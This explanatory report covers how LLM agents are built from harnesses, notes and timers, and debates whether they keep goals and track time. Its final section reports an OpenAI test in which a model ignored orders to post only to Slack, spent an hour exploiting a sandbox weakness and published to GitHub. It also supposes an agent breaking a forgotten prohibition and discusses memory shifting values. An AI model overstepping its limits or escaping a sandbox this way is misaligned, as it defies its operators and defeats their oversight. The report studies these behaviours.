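# Whether large language models can keep goals, take part in discussion and track time, and what this means for their power to act

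## How a text generator is made to act over time

A large language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each piece of text that might come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. *Agents* also run on them, but can run commands, browse the web, send messages and continue a task after the person who assigned it has left. Some agents now work on a single assignment for weeks. Researchers disagree about whether such a system can hold a goal over that time, stay in a discussion, or track how long it has been waiting. These abilities affect how much damage an agent could do with nobody directing it.

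### A single call to the model

Before a model can process text, software cuts the text into *tokens*, which are mostly short words and pieces of longer ones. Each token is an integer that points to an entry in the model's vocabulary, as Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Given the tokens $x_1, \dots, x_t$, the model computes

$p_\theta(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t)$

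which is a probability for every entry in the vocabulary, as a candidate for the next token. The symbol $\theta$ stands for the *weights*, the billions of numbers that training has set. Software draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the longer sequence. Enough repetitions give a paragraph, a program, or a command for some other piece of software. The text that the model receives is its *context*, and the *context window* is the maximum number of tokens that one call can take, input and output together.

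In ordinary use the weights $\theta$ stay fixed, however long a conversation runs. Some research systems update weights during use, but commercial agents generally do not. The model also carries nothing over from one call to the next. If a user gives her name in one message and asks for it in the next, the model can answer only because the software sends both messages in the second call. Every request Codex sends contains the whole conversation so far. OpenAI's interface has an option to refer back to an earlier response, but Bolin explains that Codex does not use it, mainly to keep each request *stateless*, meaning that the request contains everything the server needs to answer it.

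The claim that the model knows only the text it is shown is slightly too narrow, because Codex also sends back some encrypted items, such as the model's earlier reasoning, that no user can read. The software must include these items in the next request, or their content is lost. When a Codex prompt opens with exactly the same text as an earlier one, servers can also reuse their cached computation, which saves work but adds no information.

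### From one call to an agent

*Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) treats a model as a function from a context $c$ to an output $y$, and an agent as a system that combines one or more calls to the model with actions in the outside world. The software around the model is called the *harness*, and *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) gives the formula "Agent = Model + Harness". Writers use the term loosely, so de Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, proposes four necessary conditions. A harness must have a loop, without which the system would stop after one answer. It must also have tools for perceiving and changing an environment, active management of the context, and at least one control that does not depend on the model following instructions.

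The loop can be written in a few lines. Let $I$ be the standing instructions, $N$ the stored notes, $H_t$ the recent transcript and $o_t$ the newest observation, such as a user's message or the contents of a file.

1. The harness assembles the context: $c_t = (I, N, H_t, o_t)$.
2. The model produces an output, token by token: $a_t \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid c_t)$.
3. If $a_t$ requests an action, the harness carries it out and records the result as $o_{t+1}$. If $a_t$ is a final message, the loop ends.
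4. The harness appends what just happened: $H_{t+1} = H_t + (o_t, a_t)$.
5. The harness updates the notes, $N \leftarrow U(N, H_{t+1})$, and returns to step 1.

The rule $U$ can be almost anything. Often it is another action, where the model outputs a note and the harness saves it to a file. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) gives progress files and session summaries as typical forms. Whatever the form, someone or something has to select what to keep. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) points out that this is hard because an agent must decide what is worth remembering before it knows what comes next.

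$H_t$ grows with every pass and can outgrow the fixed context window, so harnesses use *compaction*, which replaces the older part of the transcript with a summary. The harness in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) checks the context after each action and compacts it if it has passed a threshold. Codex now does much the same automatically, but in an early version the user had to type a command. Compaction loses detail, and Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* (2026) notes that compacted messages can be recovered only if the system stored them. The design it describes keeps the *session*, the log of messages and actions, in durable storage outside the context window. The agent can then fetch part of the log, such as the few events before a particular moment.

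Much of an agent's performance comes from the harness, at least in coding. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) collects cases in which the model stayed the same and the harness changed. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 2% of 50 mobile-programming tasks in one harness and 12% in another, and GPT-4 went from 2.7% to 28.3% on a set of software repairs. Not all of these comparisons equalised the computing budget, so the harness may not account for the whole difference. The model and the harness are also hard to separate, because developers now train models inside particular harnesses, and harnesses tend to get simpler as models absorb their functions. Still, nearly every test of whether "a model" keeps goals or tracks time measures the model and some harness together.

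Suppose the loop ends and a new one starts tomorrow with an empty transcript. Its first context is $(I, N, \varnothing, o)$. The weights are the same on both days and contain nothing about either, so today's work can affect tomorrow's only through the instructions, the notes, or the observation. The observation can carry changes that today's work made in the world, if the new loop looks at them. If the harness keeps the transcript, that is another route.

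### Agents that sleep, and one that does not

The loop stops when the model gives a final message, so an agent that is to act next Tuesday needs something to restart it. Anthropic's developer guide *Building always-on agents* (November 2026) says that such an agent "is not actually 'always on'". It is asleep most of the time, meaning that no loop is running and no model is being called for it. In each stretch of work, called a *run*, an event arrives and the agent deals with it inside a session, saves information about what happened, and stops.

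The guide names five parts around the loop. The *event inbox* is a durable list that collects every event, whether a user's message, a notification from another program or a scheduled task. A worker process takes events from the list one at a time. If each source of events called the agent directly, two simultaneous events could start competing runs, and a crash could lose an event. *Timers* start the agent when nobody has sent it a message. *Memory* stores information between runs. *Permissions* set what the agent may do, and the *outbox* delivers its work to the user.

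Timers change how an agent looks from outside more than any other part does. OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant first released in November 2025, popularised the *heartbeat*. By default, the software started a turn every 30 minutes in the agent's main conversation so that the model could raise anything that needed attention. Its developers have since moved this into ordinary scheduled jobs, each with its own short notes. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration* describes a default "Proactive check" that still runs every 30 minutes. If the model has nothing to report, it outputs a fixed no-reply code and the user sees nothing. According to Tech Times' *Claude Managed Agents Add Cron Schedules and Credential Vaults* (2026), Anthropic added scheduled runs to its hosted agents in June 2026, along with a vault for access keys that agents can use without seeing them in plain text.

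Permissions determine which actions the agent may take freely, which need approval and which the harness blocks. In an example from Gertler and colleagues, a research agent searches and reads on its own but needs the user's consent to sign in anywhere, upload a file or submit a form. They distinguish permissions from *sandboxing*, which technically limits what the agent's programs can reach, because either can fail while the other works. For example, a process inside an intact sandbox can still delete everything in its own workspace.

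Long-running agents can be inactive for most of their lives. Baeke (2026), in *Always-on assistants that are asleep most of the day*, built a small platform for personal agents because he did not want to pay around the clock for programs that wait 99% of the time. His agents are awake for a few minutes a day, and in between the platform keeps a snapshot of each one's virtual machine. Prakash (2026), in *Long-horizon agents and durable execution*, describes an agent that orders parts for a factory. It gathers quotes, waits two days for a manager to approve the price, places the order, and waits three more weeks for the goods. The agent works only in short bursts between these waits. Cloudflare's documentation for its hosting service, *Long-running agents*, describes agents as "durable identities, not always-on processes". Saved data and schedules survive an agent's hibernation on this service,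 but variables held only in working memory do not.

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, defines an agent as always-on if it has an identity that survives restarts, keeps durable state of its own that it can change, and can use that state in later actions. An agent that runs only once a day can meet this definition, but a program that runs continuously and resets between requests does not.

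Headlong, an agent harness that the Laude Institute and MIT released in August 2026, keeps an agent running instead of leaving it idle between messages. *Headlong* (Laude Institute, 2026) describes an infinite loop that repeatedly prompts a model to choose the next thought given its past thoughts. A "thought" is a piece of generated text, which may also trigger an action. The agent has no per-user sessions. Messages from everyone on the team enter a single stream as observations, and the agent may answer at once, later or never. On its first day, the institute's shared agent, Audel, sent one colleague an unrequested audit of eight stale code branches, then wrote again ten minutes later to correct its count. Audel is also bad at keeping secrets, because whatever one person tells it feeds into every other conversation.

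These are anecdotes from Headlong's developers, and they don't measure any of the abilities at issue. The mechanism is more informative. Each stretch of thinking in Headlong ends by scheduling the next wake-up, which enters the log as a new step, and a separate tool builds the context for each call from that log. So the continuous inner monologue also consists of separate stateless calls. Unlike in Anthropic's design, the agent's own output is enough to trigger the next call, and all calls draw on one shared history.

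### A forum thread from Monday to Friday

Suppose a software project's forum has a thread about dropping support for an old file format. On Monday at 09:00, a team member asks her agent to follow the thread until Friday at 17:00, answer anyone who asks how to convert old files, and then send her a summary. A timer runs the agent every half hour, and each run starts with an empty transcript.

| Moment | What is running | What is in storage |
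|---|---|---|
| Monday, 09:00 | A run whose context holds the request and the thread's 14 comments | The request, in the inbox |
| Monday, 09:06 | Nothing | Notes, the timer, the session log; on the forum, the agent's own comment, number 15 |
| Wednesday, 11:00 | A new run whose context holds the instructions, the notes and comment 31, a question about comment 15 | The same items, with notes that now run up to comment 30 |
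| Friday, 17:00 | A last run, which writes the summary from the notes and the thread | The summary, in the outbox; the run deletes the timer |

The timer fires 208 times in those 104 hours. If a check takes a minute on average, the agent is awake for about three and a half hours of the week's work, and most checks find nothing new. No part of Monday's run is still going on Wednesday. The Wednesday run can answer the question under comment 15 only because it can find out what comment 15 was for, and this puts some fairly exact demands on the notes:

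- The job, preferably in the user's own words. A paraphrase such as "monitor the file-format thread" has already lost the part about answering questions.
- The deadline as a full date with a time zone. "Until Friday" is useless to a run that does not know which Friday.
- The address of the thread and the name of the account the agent posts from. Otherwise a later run may take comment 15 for a stranger's and reply to it.
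- The number of the last comment read, without which each run either rereads everything or answers the same person twice.
- Promises still open, for instance that the agent told somebody it would check whether the converter handles images.

A summary can read well and still omit one of these. Ding and colleagues make the same point about consolidated memory in general, which can lose the precise identifier, date or handle that a later action needs and still score well on overall recall. The timer also has to be in durable storage. If it exists only in a running program, it is lost when the program stops, and Friday's run never happens, even if the notes are good.

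The forum thread also serves as a record. Its posts are in order and usually dated, so an agent that rereads them can reconstruct much of what its notes left out. It cannot recover the deadline or the request for a summary this way, because neither was posted.

Other harnesses would handle the same week differently. Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* describes two options for the company's Hermes agent. A heartbeat continues the existing conversation with its full context, whereas a scheduled job opens a fresh session each time. With a heartbeat, Friday's context would still contain Monday's request word for word, unless the harness had already compacted the conversation. At 2,000 tokens each, 208 checks produce more than 400,000 tokens, so a harness with a lower compaction threshold would have summarised Monday's messages at some point during the week. In Headlong, the request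 would be one observation in a long stream, among other people's messages and the agent's own projects, and its influence on Friday would depend on which parts of the log went into Friday's context.

### Measuring the three abilities

An agent *keeps a goal* if its actions continue to serve the goal it was given over many steps or many runs, even when other material in the context favors different actions. To test this, an experimenter can fix a scoring rule in advance, apply it to the actions at each stage, and see whether the score falls as the work gets longer. A gradual fall is called *goal drift*. The rule should score what the agent does rather than whether it can repeat the goal, because if a harness puts the goal into every context, an agent working on something else will still quote it perfectly. Restating the goal partway through helps to explain a fall in performance. If performance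 recovers, the agent had probably lost the information; if not, the agent had the information but did not act on it.

Researchers can measure *returning to a discussion* in two simple ways, using public data such as that from Moltbook, a social network for agents. *Re-entry* is an account's return to a thread in which it has already commented, and *reply incidence* is the share of comments that receive a direct reply within a stated time. Neither measure shows whether the returning comment is relevant to what others wrote in the meantime, so a judge has to check that as well. A low figure may also reflect how an agent was set up rather than what its model can do. In the example above, an agent without a timer would never have gone back to the thread, whatever its model could have contributed.

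*Judging elapsed time* covers two separate tasks, and an agent could do badly at the first but well at the second. The first is estimating, without a clock, how long ago something happened or how long a job took. If the true duration is $d$ and the estimate is $\hat d$, then $|\log(\hat d / d)|$ is a sensible measure of error, since it treats "half as long" and "twice as long" as equally wrong. The second is using timestamps, for example to stop at 17:00 on Friday or to notice that a reply is three days late.

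Estimation is hard because, as the first formula shows, the model's output distribution depends only on the context. If a harness resumes an agent with the same context after four minutes or after four days, the distribution is the same. Any information about the interval has to come from the text, such as a timestamp, a changed file or sixteen new comments. Harnesses do not always supply a timestamp. For example, the description of the local environment that Bolin prints from Codex's opening prompt gives the working folder and the command-line program but not the time of day.

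### Four candidates for what persists

"Does it persist?" has no single answer in the forum example, because "it" could be at least four things.

The *model* persists because its weights are the same on Monday and Friday, but they hold nothing about the thread and serve many unrelated users at the same time. A *run* holds the thread in its context, but lasts only a few minutes. The *agent with its store* consists of the notes, the timer, the permissions, the forum account and whichever model the harness calls next. Osmani, in *Long-running Agents*, similarly distinguishes long-running execution, where a process works for hours or days, from persistent agency, where an identity outlives any single task. Finally, a *group of agents* may write to a shared board, where one agent can pick up a job that another dropped, so a project can continue after all its original members have stopped working.

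Changing or removing parts of the system shows how the model, a single run and the agent differ. If someone replaces the model with a newer one on Wednesday, the agent continues from its notes, perhaps in a different tone. If the Wednesday run is stopped halfway through, the timer starts a new run half an hour later. If both the notes and the timer are deleted, the job ends, unless another agent has read about it on a shared board.

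## The view that language models write text but do not act over time

Some researchers hold that the agents described above do not really pursue anything over time. In their view, a model continues whatever text it receives, and any purpose an agent shows is in that text. A person or a program has to supply the text again at every call, so the purpose can change when the text does. People who hold some version of this view mostly do not object to using agents, but they do object to treating them as if they had the stable goals and commitments of a person or a company.

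### Self-prompting loops in 2023

Programs that let a model prompt itself gave this view some early support. Auto-GPT, which the developer Toran Bruce Richards released in March 2023, asked the user for a few goals and then called OpenAI's GPT-4 repeatedly. On each call, the model produced some reasoning, a plan, a criticism of the plan and one command, such as a web search.

Auto-GPT attracted much attention but finished few long tasks. It often repeated searches, or kept dividing a job into smaller jobs without completing any. GPT-4's standard context window held about 8,000 tokens, so the model soon lost access to early steps, and usually nothing outside the model checked whether a step had worked.

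Models probably had other problems besides lost context. *What LLMs lack*, a later forum post, lists frozen weights, makeshift memory and poor agency as weaknesses, and describes "very smart models that are not very good at getting stuff done". A commenter adds that a model will sometimes explain correctly why its approach is failing and then try the same thing again. In such cases, the model has the information in its context but does not act on it.

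Auto-GPT's stalled runs in 2023 are weak evidence about current systems, since agents built on the same basic loop now work for days. Auto-GPT combined a weaker model with a small context window and a minimal harness, and we can't tell from its failures which of these caused them. The failures therefore don't establish that the loop itself was a mistake, or that no amount of re-prompting could turn a text predictor into something that pursues a goal.

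### Four defects that agents inherit from models

Perrier and Bennett (2025) state the view most systematically in *Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents*. They start from four conditions that a system should meet to be called an agent. An observer must be able to tell it apart from its surroundings and from other agents (*identifiability*). It must remain the same agent during one stretch of operation (*continuity*) and across separate ones (*persistence*). Its descriptions and actions must not contradict each other (*consistency*). In the forum thread example, continuity requires that the agent stay the same throughout Monday's six-minute run, and persistence requires that Wednesday's run belong to that same agent.

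Perrier and Bennett argue that we cannot presume agents meet these conditions, because the underlying models have four properties that they call "pathologies". One is *statelessness*. As in the forum example, a commitment made on Monday affects Wednesday's run only if something puts it back into the context. They accept that statelessness is also useful, since it lets one model serve many unrelated purposes.

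*Stochasticity* means that the same input can produce different outputs, so an observer who sees an agent behave well once cannot easily tell whether this reflects a stable trait or chance. This seems a bigger problem for identity than for goals. Two outputs sampled on Wednesday might answer comment 31 in different words, and both could still tell the reader how to convert the file. The randomness matters for the goal only when it changes what the agent does.

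*Semantic sensitivity* means that small changes in wording lead to large changes in behaviour. Jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions, exploit this. Agents that write their own notes are particularly vulnerable to it, since every paraphrase of the goal changes its wording. Perrier and Bennett also describe "context attrition", where each instruction loses weight as the surrounding text grows.

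The last defect is *linguistic intermediation*. A model receives descriptions of the world in tokens, not the things themselves, so it depends on the descriptions being complete and truthful. If somebody on the forum writes that the deadline has moved to Thursday, that sentence enters the context as text, just as the user's request did, and the model has to work out which one has authority.

In their view, adding parts to the model does not remove these defects. A transcript makes conversations more coherent, but that coherence depends on whoever selects and shortens the transcript. A memory store has the same weakness: "Memory is just another form of context." It also makes agents harder to count, because if two agents use the same model and some of the same notes, it is unclear whether they are two agents or two views of one system. Tools leave logs, which help establish who did what, but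 the same instruction may trigger a different action next time. Planning modules help too, though "a single contradictory token can unravel the entire plan".

Perrier and Bennett conjecture that some of this instability is unavoidable, because a system rigid enough to have a fixed identity would lose the versatility that makes models useful. They therefore recommend measuring how stable each agent is, and *Agent Identity Evals* (2025) proposes one way to do so. An experimenter restarts an agent several times, asks it each time who it is and what it is trying to do, and averages the similarity between successive answers. A high score shows that the agent describes its goal consistently, which is easier than acting on it.

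### Information that is available at the wrong moment

A second paper, Perrier and Bennett's *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026), examines the gap between reciting a goal and acting on it. Perrier and Bennett keep the four defects and add a fifth, which is that everything an agent needs must fit in a limited context and compete there for the model's attention. They also define the problem precisely.

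Let $g_1, \dots, g_k$ be the things that should govern an agent's choices, such as its role, its goal and its prohibitions. Each is *active* at a given step if it is present in a way that can affect the model's next output. Now take a window of steps from $u$ to $u+\Delta$, and write $s_{u+j} \models g_i$ for "$g_i$ is active at step $u+j$". There are two ways to ask whether the agent has everything it needs:

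- Occurrence: for every $i$ there is some $j$ with $s_{u+j} \models g_i$.
- Co-instantiation: there is some $j$ such that $s_{u+j} \models g_i$ for every $i$.

Occurrence requires only that each item appear at some point in the window, while co-instantiation requires all of them to appear at the same step. The weak persistence score is the share of windows that pass the first test, and the strong score is the share that pass the second, so $P_{\text{strong}} \le P_{\text{weak}}$. In the extreme case, where one rule is active only on even steps and another only on odd steps, the weak score is 1, the strong score is 0, and the agent will fail any task that requires both rules at once.

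Suppose the team member had also told her forum agent never to promise a release date, and the agent saved this in its notes. On Wednesday the harness retrieves the notes most similar to comment 31, which are about file conversion, and misses the one about dates. The agent then replies to the comment with a promise that the converter will be ready by June, even though it would state the rule correctly if asked about it.

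The proof shows that such gaps can occur but not how often, and Perrier and Bennett leave that measurement to future work. A harness that puts the same standing instructions into every context closes the formal gap for those instructions, although the model may still give them too little weight. The argument is therefore strongest for agents with large stores of notes, where each run includes only a small selection of them.

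### A blend of writers, or an actor without a fixed part

Philosophers have reached a similar view by asking what language models model. In *The Talking of the Bot with Itself*, Buckner argues that language models do not resemble a single agent. Their training text comes from tens of millions of documents by people with different beliefs and aims, which makes the models "agent smoothies". They also lack most of what guided those people's words, including memories that carry over from one chat to the next and desires pursued over the long term.

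Buckner gives the example of a chatbot that someone insults. It may answer with an angry emoji and a retort, but if the user deletes the insult from the prompt, no grudge remains. If the user replaces the angry emoji with a happy one, the model continues as though it had enjoyed a joke. Buckner limits the argument to "pure" models such as GPT-3, trained only to predict text. He thinks hidden prompts and longer context windows probably do not solve the underlying problem. He opposes treating the model itself as the agent, but he is optimistic about building agents in which a language model works alongside separate modules for memory, perception and planning, in roughly the role that inner speech has in people.

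Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe a chatbot as playing a character that the preceding text has set up. They give the example of twenty questions, in which a user asks the chatbot to think of an object and then tries to guess it. The chatbot gives answers that fit its earlier ones, without having chosen an object at the start, and finally names an object that fits them all. If the user regenerates the final reply, the chatbot sometimes names a different object, which could not happen if it had settled on one beforehand.

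They think characters work the same way. The text so far fits many characters, and each new sentence narrows the range, but never to just one. A character can appear to have goals, but the model that produces it has none, so "it is role-play all the way down".

A footnote in the same paper weakens the example considerably. The chatbot could commit to an object by writing its name in a monologue hidden from the user, and Shanahan and colleagues call the shortcoming "easily overcome". OpenAI's Codex already sends the model's earlier reasoning back with each request, which makes such a commitment possible. Shanahan and colleagues were also writing mainly about *base models*, which are trained only to predict text. They say it is unclear how well the metaphor applies after further training, and commercial agents run on models that have had a great deal of it.

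### The argument from learning on the job

A more practical argument became popular in 2025. In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), Dwarkesh Patel argued that models cannot replace most workers because they do not improve with practice. He compared refining a prompt to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at her first mistake and writing instructions for the next, who must then play Charlie Parker without any practice.

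Patel had spent over a hundred hours building tools for his own podcast. When he wrote an essay with a model, its suggestions were bad for about four paragraphs and then became useful as it learned from his corrections, but it lost what it had learned when the session ended. Summaries did not solve the problem. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, would sometimes undo an improvement that had taken much effort because the reason for it was missing from the compacted transcript. Patel gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn a white-collar job as easily as a person does.

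The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied that the difference was one of degree. People learn at work largely by noticing what went well and adjusting, and models could do the same through reinforcement learning, which trains them by rewarding good results. Current models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each example, but both are improving. Patel's argument is also about skill more than purpose, since an agent could stick to its assignment all week without getting better at it.

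Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, shared Patel's concern, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was more hopeful. Andrej Karpathy expressed a similar concern in an October 2025 interview that the programmer Simon Willison excerpted. He compared an agent to an employee or intern and said of agents doing such work, "Currently, of course they can't."

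Patel has since changed his mind about what follows from the missing ability. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025), he still thought human-level learning on the job might take another five to ten years. He called the argument that automated AI researchers would solve the problem first "super implausible" because they would lack learning abilities that children have. By November 2026 he had accepted much of that argument. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly months, and superintelligence by 2030. The speed of progress in mathematics persuaded him, along with evidence that AI was already accelerating work at Anthropic.

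Patel (2026) still observes, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, that GPT-6 "can solve Millennium Prize problems, but it can't be my video editor". But he no longer thinks this means progress will be slow, since AI research may need less of the missing ability than video editing does. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, remains closer to Patel's earlier position. He has co-founded a company to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. He considers language models roughly a quarter of intelligence, according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*.

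### From these limits to a conclusion about safety

If agents cannot sustain a purpose, they might seem unlikely to do much damage on their own. Written out, the argument needs more premises than it first appears to:

1. To do serious harm that no person directs, an AI system must keep to a purpose over many steps, and probably over many runs.
2. A language model does not keep to a purpose over time.
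3. Notes, timers and the rest of the harness do not reliably make up for this.
4. Neither models nor harnesses will improve much in this respect in the near term.
5. Therefore, autonomous harm will be limited in the near term.

Without premise 3, the argument would apply only to bare models, not to agents. Premise 1, a claim about how harm happens, could be false if a single run can do enough damage, or if one agent can continue what another has started.

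None of the writers discussed here draws this conclusion. Perrier and Bennett treat the defects as reasons to distrust agents in high-stakes work. Shanahan and colleagues warn against taking "too much comfort" from the idea of role-play. They point out that if a chatbot with access to email tricks someone into sending money, the victim loses the money even if the chatbot was only playing a part. In June 2025, Patel expected slow progress but still thought it made sense to prepare for a misaligned superintelligence in 2028.

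The 2026 paper on co-instantiation brings out a further difficulty, which is that an agent that loses track of things may forget a prohibition but remember its task. The forum agent that promised a date was still trying to help with file conversion. Forgetting would make agents safer only if they tended to forget their harmful aims before their restrictions, and the four defects give no reason to think they do.

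### What the view predicts

If the view is right, an agent's actions should drift from its goal over long runs as other text accumulates, and two runs started from the same notes should sometimes go in different directions. Rewording the goal should change the results even when the meaning stays the same. These are expectations about agents in general. Perrier and Bennett call the extent of the problem "largely an empirical question" and allow that it may hardly matter for some uses.

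If this view is right, an agent on a forum reads the thread as new text in each run, so it should seldom return to a discussion unless the harness sends it back. When it does return, it should respond more to the latest comments than to its own earlier position. Buckner describes models that swing between incompatible opinions when a user keeps telling them they are wrong. If agents share this weakness, persistent opponents should be able to talk them out of almost any position.

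Agents are also likely to judge elapsed time poorly without a clock. Shanahan and colleagues discuss a model whose training ended before the 2022 football World Cup. It names France, the 2018 winners, as champions, as a well-informed person would have in 2018. An agent that resumes work without a timestamp might likewise continue as if no time had passed.

A good harness could reduce each of these failures. If agents with full notes and a clock perform as well on Friday as on Monday, premise 3 is doubtful, even if all the claims about the bare model are correct.

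### Judging the whole agent

The main reply to this view is that the test should be whether the whole agent keeps its goal, since people deploy the whole agent, not the bare model, for tasks such as following a forum thread for a week. *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026) takes this approach in a benchmark for installed agents. Tests of a model's persona usually supply the role in the context, whereas this benchmark evaluates an agent whose stored identity persists across conversations and can be updated or rolled back under set rules.

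Perrier and Bennett concede that people and companies also change over the years, but they argue that a person persists however anyone describes her, a company persists through stable legal practices, and a conventional program persists through its code. An agent's identity, by contrast, depends on text that a model must interpret again at every call, and storing more text does not remove that dependence.

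This answer is right about the forum agent's goal and open promises, which the model has to process each time. It is wrong about the agent's timer, account and permissions, which are ordinary software and work the same way however the notes are phrased. A company's plans also depend on employees reading documents that other people wrote, and companies manage to pursue plans for years. The remaining disagreement is about how accurately agents read their own notes and how consistently they act on them.

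## The view that stored notes, timers and training already supply persistence

The opposing view judges an agent by what it does, regardless of how it does it. If the forum agent resumes its assignment after every pause and delivers the summary on Friday, it kept a goal for a week, even though the model carried nothing over from one call to the next. Someone can hold this view and still accept most of what Perrier and Bennett say about bare models. On this view, notes and timers supply what those models lack, and developers now train models to keep working.

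### A plan kept in a diary

Suppose a woman who cannot form new memories is applying for a visa. Each morning she reads in her diary that she posted the form on the 3rd, checks whether two weeks have passed, and phones the consulate if they have. It seems natural to say that she has been trying to get a visa all month, although she never remembers the day before. Her plan depends on the diary as much as other people's plans depend on their brains.

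The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued something similar in *The Extended Mind* (1998). Their character Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes addresses in a notebook, and they hold that he believes what is in it much as other people believe what they remember. Their conditions are that Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook, finds things in it easily, and trusts what he finds. More tentatively, they add that he must have endorsed each entry earlier. An agent whose harness puts the same notes into every context does well on the first two conditions, while one that retrieves only a few notes at a time does worse. The trust condition is harder to meet, because the agent should believe its own notes but not every comment on the forum.

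The functional argument also depends heavily on how reliably the agent resumes its goal, and the same model could be much more or less reliable depending on how the assignment is stored. Suppose each run has a probability $r$ of passing the assignment on correctly. If each run rewrites the note and the next run sees only that version, the assignment survives $n$ runs with probability $r^n$. For the forum agent's 208 checks, $r = 0.99$ gives about 12%, and even $r = 0.999$ gives only 81%. If the user's original request is stored word for word and every run rereads it, a misreading in one run need not affect the next, and with $r = 0.99$ about 99% of the week's checks go right.

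### Why agents get memory, and what it may do to their values

*LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, a LessWrong post from spring 2025, uses a similar patient to argue that companies will probably add memory to AI agents. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, and *alignment* is how well an AI's goals match the ones its developers intended. Much like Patel's essay, the post argues that a person with severe amnesia can do simple office work from written instructions but is not very employable, because they can't learn on the job. An agent without memory also costs more to run, since it must work out the same solution again each time. Companies therefore stand to gain from adding memory.

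When the post appeared, its author knew of no agent that directed its own long-term learning. The components already existed, including retrieval of stored text and *fine-tuning* (further training that changes a model's weights). The author thought the main obstacle was that agents were not yet competent enough to decide what to store. This part of the prediction has held up fairly well. In April 2026, Codex became able to remember a user's preferences and learn from its previous actions, according to OpenAI's *Codex for (almost) everything* (2026).

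The rest of the argument is that memory changes what an agent values. Most stored beliefs are harmless, such as which folder the reports go in. But an agent trained to be honest and helpful to people might conclude that some AIs are people too. If it saved that conclusion, it would apply the same values to those AIs. Developers would like to block such lessons and keep the useful ones, but the two are hard to separate because useful lessons usually change what the agent does as well. An agent that reflects on its values might also settle on a stable set, which could be better or worse than the original.

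The post's evidence for this is thin. It mentions chatbots that claimed to be self-aware and to want to survive, and long conversations between models that ended in radical statements, but its author had not looked into these reports closely. The author suggested testing the idea properly by giving an agent an existing memory system, placing it in a text-based world and seeing whether its beliefs shift. If they do, memory would supply persistence, but the purposes the agent carried from week to week might no longer be the ones its user gave it.

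### Order without a clock

A model might also be able to represent time without itself persisting. *Large Language Models Live in Time*, a 2026 post that its author labels "wild brainstorming", accepts that language models lack the continuous identity humans have. It draws on the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith, who listed units that don't match calendar time but might suit a model better than hours: steps in a simulated environment, tokens in a conversation, or *forward passes* (single runs of the computation that yields the next token).

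A model can still represent order in these units. Its written reasoning gives it a short history to refer back to, and its internal activity may contain a decision before the text states it. The post compares this to experiments in which Benjamin Libet recorded people's brain activity before they moved and checked its timing against their awareness of an urge to move. If models have a similar gap, researchers might detect a deceptive plan before the model acts on it. However, the post has no measurements. It also treats written reasoning as a kind of short-term memory, which is in tension with its conclusion that this reasoning probably does not cause the model's answer.

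Even so, an agent could register that step seven follows step six, or that a promise is still unfulfilled, without a lasting self or knowledge of the date. That is enough to follow a plan written as a list of steps, but if the plan ends on Friday, the harness has to supply the date.

### Training that rewards carrying on

Carlsmith also defined an *episode* as the stretch of time over which training pushes a model to do well. Developers can lengthen it by training on longer tasks. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores each episode, and training makes the actions in high-scoring episodes more likely. In its simplest form, the adjustment to the weights follows

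$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[ R \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(a_t \mid c_t) \right]$

where $J$ is the expected score, $R$ is the score for a whole episode, and $a_t$ and $c_t$ are the action and the context at step $t$. The single score $R$ multiplies every term in the sum. If an agent fails nine times and succeeds on the tenth try, training reinforces the tenth try and also every decision to go on after a failure. If it stops after two failures, it scores zero and training reinforces nothing.

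Suppose each try succeeds with probability $q$, independently of the others. An agent that allows itself $k$ tries then succeeds with probability $1-(1-q)^k$. At $q = 0.1$, one try succeeds 10% of the time, and at least one of twenty tries succeeds 88% of the time. Training that rewards success can therefore produce persistence even if nobody intended it, as a general habit, stored in the weights, of pursuing whatever goal the context contains. A model with this habit could keep trying after repeated failures even if it remembered none of its earlier tasks.

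Developers can also include parts of the harness in training. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was OpenAI's first model "natively trained" to work across several context windows through compaction, and in internal evaluations it worked on a task for more than 24 hours (OpenAI, *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max*, 2025). OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* reports more than seven hours for the earlier GPT-5-Codex. In *Run long horizon tasks with Codex*, Choi (2026) told a later model to build a design tool from an empty project. It ran for about 25 hours, used about 13 million tokens and wrote about 30,000 lines of code. These are OpenAI's own trials, and running time is a poor measure of whether an agent kept its goal, because an agent can keep running after losing it.

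How models respond when something blocks them is more informative. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they hit the limits of their sandbox, but this one often kept trying. In one test, it worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, with orders to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. The model instead followed the contest's instructions, which called for a submission on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. It spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then published its results, a step that earlier models had given up on.

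So the model was persistent, but it was following the wrong instruction. OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs, and that training them to remember kept a model aligned for longer. Persisting with a task and remembering what the user asked for seem to be separate abilities, and training can improve one well before the other.

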